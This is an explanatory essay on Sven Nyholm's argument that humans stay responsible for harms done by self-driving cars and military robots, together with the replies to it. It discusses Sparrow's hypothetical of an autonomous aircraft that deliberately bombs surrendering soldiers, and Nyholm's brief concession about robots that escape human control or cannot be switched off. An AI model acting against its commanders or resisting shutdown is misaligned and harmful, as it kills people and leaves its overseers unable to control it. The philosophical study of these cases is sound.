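# Sven Nyholm on the agency of automated systems and who is responsible for the harm they cause

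## The responsibility gap before Nyholm's paper, 2004–2016

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) is a paper by the philosopher Sven Nyholm on who is responsible when a self-driving car or a military robot injures or kills someone. Nyholm argues that these machines are agents, in the sense that they can act, but that they act in collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage. He concludes that the humans are therefore responsible, and that there is less reason than many ethicists had supposed to fear a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

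The fear rests on the ordinary idea that a person can cause something without being morally responsible for it. Few people would blame a driver who causes a death during a first, unforeseeable seizure, because she had no control over the car. Nor would they blame a cook who poisons a guest with mushrooms that a reputable shop had mislabelled, since he could not have known. Accounts of moral responsibility usually require both control and foresight. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, uses a version in which a responsible person knows the facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. Other people may then ask her to explain herself, and may rightly resent, censure, thank or praise her for what she did.

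### Machines that learn

Matthias observed that, under the control condition, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does as long as it works to the manufacturer's specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. The manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating manual, from which the user learns what to expect of the machine. For candles, common knowledge takes the place of a manual.

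The rule does not cover every loss. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias accepted this, but he worried that machine learning would turn an occasional accident into a large and growing class of cases.

Matthias showed how by changing the example so that the rover steers itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores an image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the rover chose its route using data it gathered after landing. Matthias gave a similar example of an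 office lift that adapts to traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting.

Matthias based his argument on two technical facts. First, a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which a programmer cannot read as she would read lines of code. She can only test the network and watch what it does. Second, a system that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, may go on learning while it is in service. It has to make errors to learn this way, so the programmer has to permit them. Human supervision will not always help, since some machines act too fast or use more information than the supervisor has. Matthias concluded that for a class of machine actions, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility. He called these cases the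 responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he thought this was unrealistic.

Matthias thought responsibility required a great deal of foresight. He granted in a footnote that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he treated this as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift did on a particular day. He also dismissed statistical predictions, arguing that a known error rate is no guarantee against error. Yet a man who speeds through a village cannot predict which child he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all, and people still blame him. If knowing the kind of risk is enough for responsibility, much of Matthias's responsibility gap disappears.

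### A war crime without a culprit

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow described a case in which that reply is harder to give. An aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The machine does this deliberately and for its own reasons, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or the attack is meant to frighten those who are watching. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes. Sparrow asked who should be charged when the pilot is a machine, and considered the candidates in turn.

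The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they told the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. More fundamentally, an autonomous system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers did not predict or encourage, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

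Sparrow also considered the commanding officer. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, and Sparrow accepted that the same treatment may suit a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the weapon he imagined chooses its own targets. The officer's orders influence that choice without determining it, and the less they determine it, the less fair it is to punish him for the result.

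The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow held that nobody can be morally responsible unless it is at least conceivable to punish them, and that punishment must make them suffer in a way that could move others to sympathy or to remorse if the verdict proved mistaken. He did not believe machines would ever meet this condition. If they did, they would be persons, their destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending them to war instead of soldiers.

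He compared this predicament to that of child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but do not understand enough to bear the guilt themselves. He thought a just war requires that someone can answer for each killing, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy, so he concluded that deploying such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow's argument is conditional. He took no position on whether any existing or future weapon is truly autonomous, and he likened those in service to other long-range weapons that may go astray. He also granted that requiring a human to approve every lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, though he expected the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to erode that requirement. Nyholm summarises him as holding that automated weapons do act independently, for reasons of their own, but Sparrow only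 supposed this to see what would follow.

### Crashes that nobody could have prevented

Self-driving cars raise a less dramatic problem, which Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin took up in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014). The car they consider has no motives. They assume it is safer than the average driver but still occasionally hits someone.

The manufacturer is the obvious party to hold liable. But if manufacturers had to bear the full cost of every crash, they might stop developing autonomous cars, and even a 5 per cent fall in accidents would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States. The philosopher Patrick Lin had objected that the people saved would not be the same people as those killed, so the cars would trade some lives for others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answered that each person's risk at the time of the decision is what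 matters. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, but it was still in that person's interest to have one. They argued that unless the new cars raise the risk for some identifiable group, the state has a strong moral reason to limit manufacturers' liability, though not to remove it. They wanted a company to remain liable if it knowingly sells a dangerous car because the repair is too expensive, as happened with the Ford Pinto, and they thought some liability would encourage manufacturers to improve their cars. Nyholm therefore overstates their view when he summarizes it as saying that manufacturers should not be responsible.

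The law could give the person in the car a duty to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accepted such a duty as long as it reduces accidents, so they found it attractive for the early years of the technology. After that, they doubted that anyone could fulfil it. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany had about one accident with injuries per 1.46 million kilometres. If automated cars do better, an idle passenger would have to stay alert for a danger that arises once in perhaps two million kilometres. They argued that the state defames a person when it publicly blames him for a death he had no real chance to prevent.

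Every user of a self-driving car chooses to put a dangerous machine on the road, knowing that it might hit someone. Blaming only the user whose car crashed would make his guilt depend on chance. Philosophers call this idea moral luck, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin rejected it. They argued that all users share responsibility for the risk and so should share its cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on the miles they drive. This responsibility is financial, not criminal, and doesn't imply that anyone did wrong.

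### Who pays and who deserves punishment

A fund of this kind compensates the victim's family but might not satisfy them, a problem John Danaher took up in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When a drunk driver injures a pedestrian, he causes the injury, is to blame for it, pays compensation and goes to prison. When a robot causes the injury, blame, compensation and punishment may not all fall on the same party. Danaher thought the law could deal with compensation well enough through insurance or strict liability, which obliges a party to pay whether or not it was at fault, but he thought punishment was a harder problem.

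Danaher argued that people who suffer harm look for a culprit. Experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley suggest that people want punishment to fit the wrong and the wrongdoer's guilt, whatever they say about deterrence. He expected robots to cause more harm as they take over more work, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaces. But a robot probably lacks the intentions and the grasp of moral reasons that make someone deserve punishment. Its makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent, and any blame they do bear is spread thinly over a large team. So people will want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, a mismatch Danaher called the retribution gap.

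A strict retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers should suffer because and only because they deserve to, may reply that nothing has gone wrong, since no guilty person has escaped punishment. Danaher conceded this, but he saw a danger that an angry public would find a scapegoat. He considered making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops, but he had reservations about that too.

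His gap therefore differs from Matthias's and Sparrow's. It could exist even in a society that had settled every question of compensation, and it depends on what people feel as well as on what is just. Nyholm raises it as a problem for Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin because many people would not accept a tax as a response to a death.

### Two crashes and an assumption

Nyholm opens with two accidents that gave the debate real cases while Danaher's paper was new. On 14 February 2016, a Lexus that Google had converted to drive itself hit the side of a bus in Mountain View, California, as Andy Valvur reported in *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016). Nobody was hurt. Other road users had been at fault in earlier bumps, according to the BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus*, but this time Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility." It added that its test driver, too, had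 expected the bus to slow down or stop, and it promised to improve the software.

On 7 May Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, ran under a lorry trailer that was crossing the highway. Neither he nor the system had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Nyholm quotes Tesla as responding that the customer is "always in control and responsible". The company's post of 30 June, which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full, is worded slightly differently: drivers who enable Autopilot acknowledge that "you need to maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle". The post also does not contain the promise of better sensors that Nyholm reports. In both versions Tesla assigns responsibility to the driver, whereas Google accepted a share of it in its own case.

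Investigators later spread responsibility for the crash more widely. The NTSB, the US agency that examines transport accidents, attributed it to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. Fortune (2017) reported that the agency also named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor, because the system let drivers take their eyes off the road for long periods despite Tesla's warnings. These findings came out in September 2017, two months after Nyholm's paper appeared online. They support doubts about whether people can supervise a car that rarely needs them to intervene.

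They also describe a case with several candidates for blame, which is not what Matthias meant by a gap. Nyholm defines gaps more broadly, as "cases where it is unclear or indeterminate who is morally or legally responsible" for an outcome. His definition includes harms for which some human being is surely responsible, but nobody can tell which one.

Nyholm was struck by how readily contributors to this literature treated the machines as agents that act on their own. Lin wrote of cars that would have to replicate human decision-making, and Sparrow of weapons that choose their targets. Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher of technology, wrote that with an automated car "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". Nyholm thinks the worry about responsibility gaps depends on seeing the machines this way. Someone who knowingly runs a dangerous device on a randomising algorithm cannot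 predict or control it, but is plainly responsible for the damage. Unpredictability therefore creates a gap only if it comes from some significant agency in the machine itself.

Nyholm's diagnosis fits some of his targets better than others. Danaher stipulated robots with a high degree of independence, and in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post for the IEET in March 2016, he had already written that the credibility of such gaps depends on how autonomous the robots are. Sparrow's conclusion likewise depends on the weapon making choices. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's case against blaming the passenger rests on the limits of human attention, so it would hold even for a car with no agency, provided the car failed rarely and without warning. Matthias, whom Nyholm does not cite, relied on the loss of prediction and control that comes with learning, so the relevant objection to him is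 the randomising device, whether or not his rover acts on its own.

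## Nyholm's argument, 2017–2018

Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents, but he denies that they act on their own. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine's unpredictability creates a responsibility gap only if it comes from some independent agency in the machine.
2. Self-driving cars and military robots can pursue goals, follow rules and defer to a supervisor. They cannot answer criticism, so they cannot be responsible for what they do.
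3. Humans set these machines' goals and supervise their work. The machines therefore act together with humans and not independently.
4. When a responsible agent starts, supervises and manages a joint activity with an agent who cannot be responsible, the responsible agent is responsible for what they do together.
5. Some human is therefore responsible for what the car or the robot does, and the hard question is which human.

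### The randomising device

Nyholm supports the first step with his example of the dangerous randomising device, which is a good reply to the view that unpredictability is in itself an excuse. But the owner of the device knows the kind of risk she is taking, and she could have left it switched off. If a reputable shop had sold it to her as a harmless toy, few people would blame her. Most buyers of a self-driving car are somewhere between these two cases. They know that such cars occasionally crash, but they may have good reason to believe that the car drives more safely than they do.

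The example also does not quite establish that a gap requires independent agency in the machine. It shows that a person can be responsible for an unpredictable machine that has no agency, but not whether she would still be responsible if it had some. Nyholm largely agrees on this point with the writers he criticises. He accepts that a strongly independent machine might create a gap, but argues that cars and military robots are not machines of that kind.

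### Four grades of agency

Philosophers often approach agency through intention. Following Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, they ask under what description an action was intentional, or for what reason the agent did it. Nyholm does not object to this in general, but with robots he prefers to begin with what the system can do. He calls his approach functionalist because it distinguishes kinds of agency by the functions an agent can perform. He can therefore call a car an agent without first deciding whether it has intentions. He defines four grades of agency, each more demanding than the one before.

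*Basic agency* is pursuing goals on the basis of representations of one's surroundings. Nyholm's example comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagined a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts each one it finds in a bucket. The robot may be unable to do anything else, so Nyholm calls its agency "domain-specific", meaning that it is confined to a limited setting. A self-driving car has basic agency in traffic because it pursues the goal of reaching a destination, using its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to find its way.

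*Principled agency* is the pursuit of goals within rules. A player in a match tries to score, but only in ways the rules allow. Engineers program self-driving cars to strictly follow traffic rules, so the cars have principled agency too.

*Supervised and deferential agency* is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over from it, as a referee can stop a player. Nyholm says the authority over an automated car may be the person inside, who can take over some or all of the driving. It may also be the engineers who monitor the cars and update their software and hardware.

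The engineers fit this definition less well than the driver does, because a driver can brake before the car hits a bus, while an engineer who studies the data afterward can only make future crashes less likely. Since Nyholm counts both as supervisors, even a car that nobody could stop in time would qualify as supervised, provided that its maker kept issuing updates.

*Responsible agency* includes the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and to respond by defending the conduct or changing it. A responsible agent may defend her conduct by appealing to principles she thinks others could also accept. She and her critics are roughly equals, because they owe each other reasons and cannot simply give each other orders. The cars Nyholm had in mind could not discuss the reasons for and against what they did, or take responsibility for it, so they had only the first three grades of agency.

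Nyholm does not intend the list to be complete. He mentions that Kantians would want to add agents who act on principles they adopted because they think everyone could follow them as laws. But he needs only four grades to argue that a machine can be a fairly sophisticated agent without being able to bear responsibility.

### Acting alone and acting together

A small child is in a similar position to the car. It can cross a room to fetch its toys, and it has to answer to its parents and can follow the rules they set. It probably cannot yet argue for or against what it has done, though it soon will. The child can also do many more kinds of things than the car.

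Nyholm uses the child to separate individual agency, which is doing something on one's own, from collaborative agency, which is doing it together with someone else. An agent can be supervised in either case. A child who plays with its toys because it wants to is playing on its own, even if its parents keep an eye on it. But if a parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure it does the job as the parent wants, the parent has set the goal and is regulating the work. Nyholm regards this as something the two do together, even if the child does most of the raking.

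So the test is who initiated the supervised activity. The person who needs groceries decides that the car will go to the store, while designers and lawmakers set its safety goals and traffic rules. The car therefore acts in collaboration with humans, even though it may do most of the driving. A military robot likewise pursues strategic goals set by its commanding officers, who will stop using it or ask the engineers to change it if they are dissatisfied.

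Nyholm found a similar view in a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military. The board wrote that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree". He also quotes the philosopher David Gunkel, who suggested the corporation, where agency is spread over many people, as a precedent for thinking about machines. Nyholm concludes from such comparisons that we should approach these cases with theories of collaboration in which some members work under the authority of others, rather than theories of individual responsibility. Most philosophers of joint action would require more than a common task and a supervisor, in particular a shared intention.

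Another difficulty is that the test classifies an activity by who started it, but harm often comes from a smaller choice made along the way. A child who is raking leaves on a parent's orders may throw the rake at a passing cyclist, and it would be odd to say that parent and child did this together. Similarly, Sparrow's imaginary aircraft seems to be collaborating with the officers who sent it into battle, yet it bombs the surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. Nyholm could reply that an aircraft that defies its officers is no longer deferring to them, so the collaboration has ended. He would then have to explain why a collaboration does not also end whenever a car does something that its passenger and its makers did not want.

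Nyholm closes the paper with a table that compares the car, the child and an adult:

| Capacity | Self-driving car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without supervision or deference |
| Responsible agency | No | No | Yes |
| Acting individually or independently | No | Yes | Yes |
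| Taking part in a collaboration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being the responsible authority in a collaboration | No | No | Yes |

The car differs from the child in only one row: it cannot act on its own. By Nyholm's test, this depends on where the car's goals come from, so better sensors or planning would not make it independent as long as people still told it where to go.

### Five cases

Earlier writers had concentrated on accidents and malfunctions. Nyholm starts instead with collaborations that go as intended, and asks who is responsible for them.

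In Nyholm's example, an adult and a child rob a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea, but the child carries the gun and does most of the work. The adult watches and would start giving orders if necessary. Nyholm thinks it is clear that we would hold the adult responsible, while the child may not be responsible at all. Who did more of the work does not matter, because the adult initiates, supervises and manages the robbery and, unlike the child, is a fully responsible moral agent.

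He then applies the same reasoning to a person in a car that is driving itself. The car does most of the driving, but she actively supervises it and would take over or give it different instructions if she needed to, so Nyholm holds her responsible. He models this case on the Tesla crash and notes that Tesla favoured the same answer.

If the car's makers monitor it and regularly update it so that it drives as they think it should, Nyholm instead finds it more intuitive to regard them as mainly responsible. This case resembles the Google crash.

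The two remaining cases are military. In the first, commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it does not help to achieve them. Nyholm holds the officers responsible. He refers to the idea of command responsibility, by which a superior is responsible for what subordinates do. He sees a clear parallel with the person who supervises her car. In the second case, the robot's designers also monitor whether the officers are satisfied and update the robot to match the officers' preferences and judgements, so both groups supervise it. Nyholm does not choose between them, but he thinks it makes much more sense to ask which of them is most responsible than to worry that nobody is.

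The bank robbery is a weaker model for a crash than Nyholm suggests. The adult worked with the child in order to rob the bank, but nobody gets into a self-driving car in order to crash it. A closer comparison would be a child who is raking leaves under a parent's eye and accidentally hits a passer-by with the rake. Most people would blame the parent if the child had been swinging the rake about all afternoon, but they might not if nothing like that had ever happened before. Their judgment depends on what the parent could have foreseen and prevented, and foresight and control are the same conditions that led Matthias to the responsibility gap. So even if a human and a car are acting together, showing that the human is to blame for an accident takes a further argument.

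Nyholm's case of the supervised car is also idealised. He stipulates that the human would take over if needed, but in many crashes, including Joshua Brown's, the human did not. Someone who fails to supervise the car as she should may still be responsible, because she neglected a duty or because she chose to use the car at all, but not because she was actively supervising it.

### Finding the responsible humans

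Officers and military engineers work for the same side, but the owner and the manufacturer of a private car may have no common project. Suppose someone buys a car that the manufacturer continues to monitor and update. She can send it to the grocery store, but the company determines how it gets there. Nyholm describes the car as collaborating with both, since it helps the owner travel and the company provide a service. This makes it hard to say which of them is more responsible, or which parts of the car's conduct each is responsible for.

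Nyholm calls these "very difficult questions" and does not try to answer them. He suggests five other questions that should help to find the "responsibility-loci", his term for the people or groups with whom responsibility lies:

- Who is supervising and controlling the car while it drives itself?
- Who is able at that moment to start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
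- Who is better placed to observe how it actually behaves on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

He asks the same questions about military robots, replacing the road with the battlefield. He does not rank the questions or say how to combine the answers. They are mostly about who has power over the machine and who can see what it is doing. None is directly about whether someone knew of a particular defect and did nothing about it, although this was the main charge against Ford over the Pinto.

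Nyholm adds that ownership and roles also matter, because people can be responsible for things they do not directly control. A landlord, for instance, may be responsible for a loose roof tile he has never seen. If owning a car or holding a post in the company that made it can be enough to make someone responsible, then people could still bear some responsibility for the car even if critics showed that people and cars do not really collaborate.

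### Robots outside human control

Nyholm accepts that responsibility gaps are possible. He says there might be a genuine gap if a military robot were to "magically materialize out of nowhere" and join a battle, since it might be unclear whether any of the humans there were responsible for it. He also allows that people could lose control of an advanced robot or be unable to switch it off. Such a robot would no longer be collaborating with anyone, and he accepts that real gaps could appear in this case too.

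Nyholm does not want these possibilities to shape how people think about machines they can update and at least indirectly control. He thinks philosophers should develop a separate account of robots that are out of control, but he does not attempt one. He therefore concludes that there is less reason to worry about responsibility gaps in the cases people typically face when they build and use automated cars and weapons.

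Whether those cases remain typical depends partly on what engineers build. Nyholm thinks it is "imperative" to design and use cars and weapons that people can control, and can update or at least stop. He thinks such machines should have supervised and deferential agency, and perhaps no other kind. But he allows that someone building a robot friend or lover might reasonably want it to be much more independent.

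Nyholm may concede too much in allowing a responsibility gap for robots that escape control. Unlike the robot that materialises from nowhere, these robots have makers and users. If those people knew they might be unable to stop the robot, they were in much the same position as the owner of the randomising device. To preserve the gap, Nyholm would have to explain why the robot's agency makes a difference. The gap is more plausible if nobody had reason to expect the loss of control, but then ignorance would excuse the makers and users, as it would if the machine had no agency.

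In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), a survey article, Nyholm repeats that it is better to think of human–robot collaborations, "within which humans play the most important roles". But he now writes of the cars' "apparent agency", which is more cautious than his earlier claim that it makes sense to attribute fairly sophisticated agency to them. This change does not strengthen the case for a responsibility gap. If the cars only appear to be agents, they cannot literally collaborate with anyone, but they also lack the independent agency that he thought a gap required.

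## Replies and rival accounts, 2019–2023

*Science and Engineering Ethics*, which had published Nyholm's paper, carried two direct replies. Roos de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, agreed with him that self-driving cars do not act independently of people, but thought responsibility gaps were still a worry. Sebastian Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agreed that people are responsible for what the cars do, but denied that people and cars act together.

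### One car, two collaborations

Nyholm had proposed five questions for identifying who is responsible for a car's conduct. De Jong pointed out that each question may have a different answer. One person may be able to stop the car, while another updates its software. A third may be best placed to monitor its driving, and the car may drive the way a fourth prefers. Someone could therefore answer all five questions and still not know which of these people to blame.

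De Jong's main example is Nyholm's own case of an owner who sends her car to the grocery store while its maker determines how it gets there. Nyholm described one car collaborating with both parties, but de Jong saw two separate collaborations that involve the same car. The owner and the programmers have different goals and perhaps conflicting interests, and neither takes orders from the other. If the car crashes because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time, it is unclear whether to blame the owner or the programmers. Unlike Nyholm's bank robbery, which had one adult in charge, this case has two parties who are each in charge of something. They have no common project that would make them jointly responsible, even though the owner bought the car from the company.

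De Jong also thought that Nyholm treats machines too simply as means to human goals. Following the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, she noted that technologies shape what people want and do, which Nyholm does not discuss. Joshua Brown's crash illustrates this well, because the engineers who gave him so little to do as a supervisor may have helped cause his failure.

### Command responsibility and many hands

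A legislature could decide in advance that one party must answer for the car whatever happens, much as a commander may have to answer for the crimes of his troops. De Jong read Nyholm as leaning towards such a rule, although Nyholm mentions command responsibility only as a parallel. She drew on three objections from Danaher: a strict rule may blame people more than they seem to deserve, it may discourage companies from developing useful robots, and it is hard to apply to organisations without a clear hierarchy. She set aside the second objection, and mentioned in a footnote that Volvo, Google and Mercedes had already promised to accept full responsibility if their autonomous cars caused a collision.

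The objection about desert creates a dilemma for any law that always held Tesla's senior managers responsible. Sooner or later, one of their cars would crash in a way they could hardly have anticipated. If the court applied the law anyway, many people would think the punishment unfair. If it reduced the blame to fit what the managers could have known, the victim's family would see nobody blamed in proportion to the death.

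De Jong conceded that Nyholm seems able to avoid this, because he can blame several people at once. If each person gets the blame they deserve, the total might match what the harm calls for. But somebody would first have to find out who did what, and a car's components, algorithms and software often come from networks of companies with no common management. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a bad outcome that none of them directly caused or intended.

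Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, show how many parties may be involved. Their example includes a driver, a car manufacturer, a company that supplies the digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose data the system uses, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. De Jong doubted that anyone could trace each person's part in a crash when so many people are involved, or that blaming everyone a little would add up to enough blame.

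It is not obvious, though, why blame should add up to anything. If a supplier, a tester and an owner each make a small mistake, each deserves mild blame, and this may still be true if the mistakes together kill someone. The victim's family may feel that this is far too little, because no culprit's guilt matches their anger. That is Danaher's retribution gap, and it doesn't imply that anyone has escaped the blame they deserve. De Jong's argument about adding up blame therefore supports the retribution gap more than the responsibility gap. She explicitly took no position on whether the desire for retribution is justified.

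Her argument about dividing responsibility is harder to answer. Nyholm could reply that responsibility can exist even when it is hard to divide. If two campers leave their fires burning and a forest burns down, both are responsible, even if nobody can tell how much of the damage each fire caused. This is a good reply if a responsibility gap means that nobody can justly be held responsible.

But Nyholm's own definition is broader, because it also covers cases where it is unclear who is responsible. Suppose a car crashes because of how it chose to cross a junction, and nobody can tell whether the owner or the maker is responsible for that choice. Then it is also unclear who is responsible for the crash, so there is a gap by Nyholm's definition.

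Elsewhere Nyholm seems to use a narrower definition of a responsibility gap. In his example, a robot that materialises on a battlefield might create a gap because it is unclear whether *any* of the humans are responsible. If he had kept to this definition, most of de Jong's cases would not count as gaps, because some of the people involved are surely responsible. Under the broader definition, he has to concede a good deal to her.

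Nyholm and others used the term "responsibility gap" loosely. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) describes the existing concept as defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" ("epistemic" refers to what people know) and "control misalignments".

### Does a passenger act together with her car?

Köhler agreed with Nyholm that self-driving cars have supervised agency, and he accepted Nyholm's verdicts about who is responsible. He objected only to the inference from supervised agency to collaboration.

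Two friends who go for a walk are acting together, while two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not. According to Köhler, all philosophical accounts of acting together explain this difference by a shared intention, but they disagree about what a shared intention is. For Margaret Gilbert it involves commitments that oblige each party to do its part, so an agent that cannot have obligations cannot share an intention. For John Searle it requires an intention of the form "we intend", which is a basic biological phenomenon, so a car would be unable to share an intention on either account.

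Köhler thought that Nyholm's best hope was Michael Bratman, whose account is less demanding. Suppose Anna and Ben are walking home. As Köhler reports Bratman's view, they share an intention to do so if and only if:

1. Anna intends that they walk home, and Ben intends that they walk home.
2. Each intends that they do this in accordance with, and because of, both of these intentions and subplans that mesh.
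3. Both facts are common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh if some way of walking home would carry out both. If Anna insists on the river path and Ben on the main road, their subplans do not mesh until one of them gives way.

Suppose a passenger tells her car to drive home. On a natural description, the car intends to reach a certain address, and the passenger intends to *use* the car to get there. Neither intends that *they* drive home, and the car does its job just as well without any such intention. So the pair fails Bratman's first condition, and also the other two, since these concern the intentions that the first requires. Köhler argued that supervising an agent is not enough to make its work a joint activity, because most AI systems will not need to share intentions with people. He did not deny that someone could build a machine that does.

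Nyholm could object that Bratman describes equals, whereas Nyholm wanted "hierarchical models" of collaboration. Köhler answered this with the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account, in which one party has authority over the other. The party in authority intends the other to adopt her orders as his subplans and to adjust his other subplans to fit. He intends to do so, and both know of these intentions. When a foreman and an assistant move a piano, for example, the foreman decides who lifts which end.

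But both men must still intend that they move the piano. Shapiro changes how the subplans come to mesh but keeps Bratman's first condition, which the passenger and the car do not meet. Köhler added that Shapiro prefers a weaker account, in which the participants only have to accept a shared plan, but a passenger and a car do not need to accept one either.

### A thinner idea of collaboration

By Bratman's standard, some of Nyholm's human examples might not be collaborations either. A child who has to rake leaves may intend only to finish and go back indoors. This suggests that Nyholm was using "collaboration" more loosely from the start. He could say that two agents collaborate whenever one sets a goal and supervises while the other pursues it and defers to the first. Cars would then collaborate with people by definition, whatever their intentions.

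Nyholm returned to collaboration and responsibility in his book *Humans and Robots* (2020). According to Martin Sand's review (2020), Nyholm doubts there is always a clear answer to whether a robot is an agent, and he regards the question as a normative one, connected with how we allocate responsibility. Since people readily treat robots as if they were human, he recommends looking for "acceptable ways of interpreting robots as some sorts of agents". Sand asked what happens if the only acceptable interpretation is that a robot is not an agent at all.

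The thinner definition would let Nyholm keep the word "collaboration" but not use it as he wanted. He told philosophers to look to theories of acting together, such as Gilbert's, instead of theories of individual responsibility. If Köhler is right that all such theories require a shared intention, they don't apply where there is none. The passenger would then be responsible simply because she chose the trip and can stop the car, which one could also say of someone riding a horse.

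### Robots as trained animals

Köhler based his own account on that comparison. He argued that the passenger uses the car as an instrument, and that many norms already govern the use of instruments, including those that are agents. People ride horses, send dogs to look for drugs and keep cats to catch mice. A police dog, like a self-driving car, can pursue a goal under supervision, yet nobody concludes that the dog's bites create a responsibility gap.

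The norms differ for those who supply the animal and those who use it. A trainer must prepare the dog well enough for its job and make sure a handler can keep reasonable control of it. He must also warn the buyer of the risks and check that the people who will work with the dog know how. The handler must learn about the risks, protect bystanders and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. Whoever neglects these duties is responsible if something goes wrong as a result. Köhler thought that designers and users of AI have similar but stricter duties, because they have much more control over their machines than people have over animals.

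This last claim is doubtful for machines that learn. An engineer decides far more about a car than a breeder does about a dog, but she may not understand what the car's neural network has learned. A passenger in a driverless taxi probably has less control over it than a rider has over a horse.

Köhler also had to account for unpredictability. A strong chess engine's moves are unpredictable but harmless. But someone who sends an armed robot into battle, knowing that nobody can predict how it will carry out its task, is reckless and therefore responsible for the result. The same reply could be made to Sparrow's case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, because the officer chose to use a weapon that might do this, even though he did not choose the massacre itself.

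Most makers of self-driving cars aim for something more reliable, but they can never rule out harm altogether. A user who knows of the remaining risk will often be responsible if harm occurs, depending on how likely and how serious it was and on whether the designers did what they should have. If the risk was low enough and everybody took due care, Köhler thought we should call the harm an accident. Nobody is then responsible, and nobody ought to be, so there is no responsibility gap.

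Matthias could agree about a single Mars rover, but he feared that learning machines would cause a great many such accidents. Köhler's answer also requires that we can say what due care is. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had made a similar point about bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci objected that this assumes what is in dispute. Lawyers still debate how far we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges and buildings.

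Both Nyholm and Köhler hold the humans responsible in Nyholm's cases. Köhler extended his explanation even to the bank robbery, where he thought the adult uses the child as an instrument. The difference between them matters more for accidents. A well-maintained car might swerve into a cyclist too quickly for its owner to react, even though she is watching the road. Nyholm seems to hold her responsible because she initiated the trip and was supervising the car. For Köhler it also matters whether she took due care, and if she did, we should ask whether the designers did too. Köhler's account is more plausible because it includes the foresight and control that Nyholm's robbery analogy leaves out.

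Köhler's account also works better for de Jong's case of the owner and manufacturer, who can have duties without sharing a project, just as a dog's handler and trainer can. Tracing a fault through a long chain of suppliers remains difficult.

Köhler's account of responsibility does not require the car to be an agent. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an indeterministic machine if each has a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander. Nyholm can accept this and still conclude that people are responsible, but he could no longer base that conclusion on collaboration between people and machines.

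### The word "collaboration"

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), objected to describing people's dealings with AI systems as collaboration. They argued that the word implies partners of similar status, who have, or at least behave as if they have, comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. This is not a strong objection to Nyholm, who never suggests that a car is its passenger's equal and models their relationship on that of a child and the adult in charge. Evans, Robbins and Bryson held instead that a machine may have considerable independence in how it achieves its ends, but that at least one human always chooses those ends, which is also fairly close to Nyholm's view.

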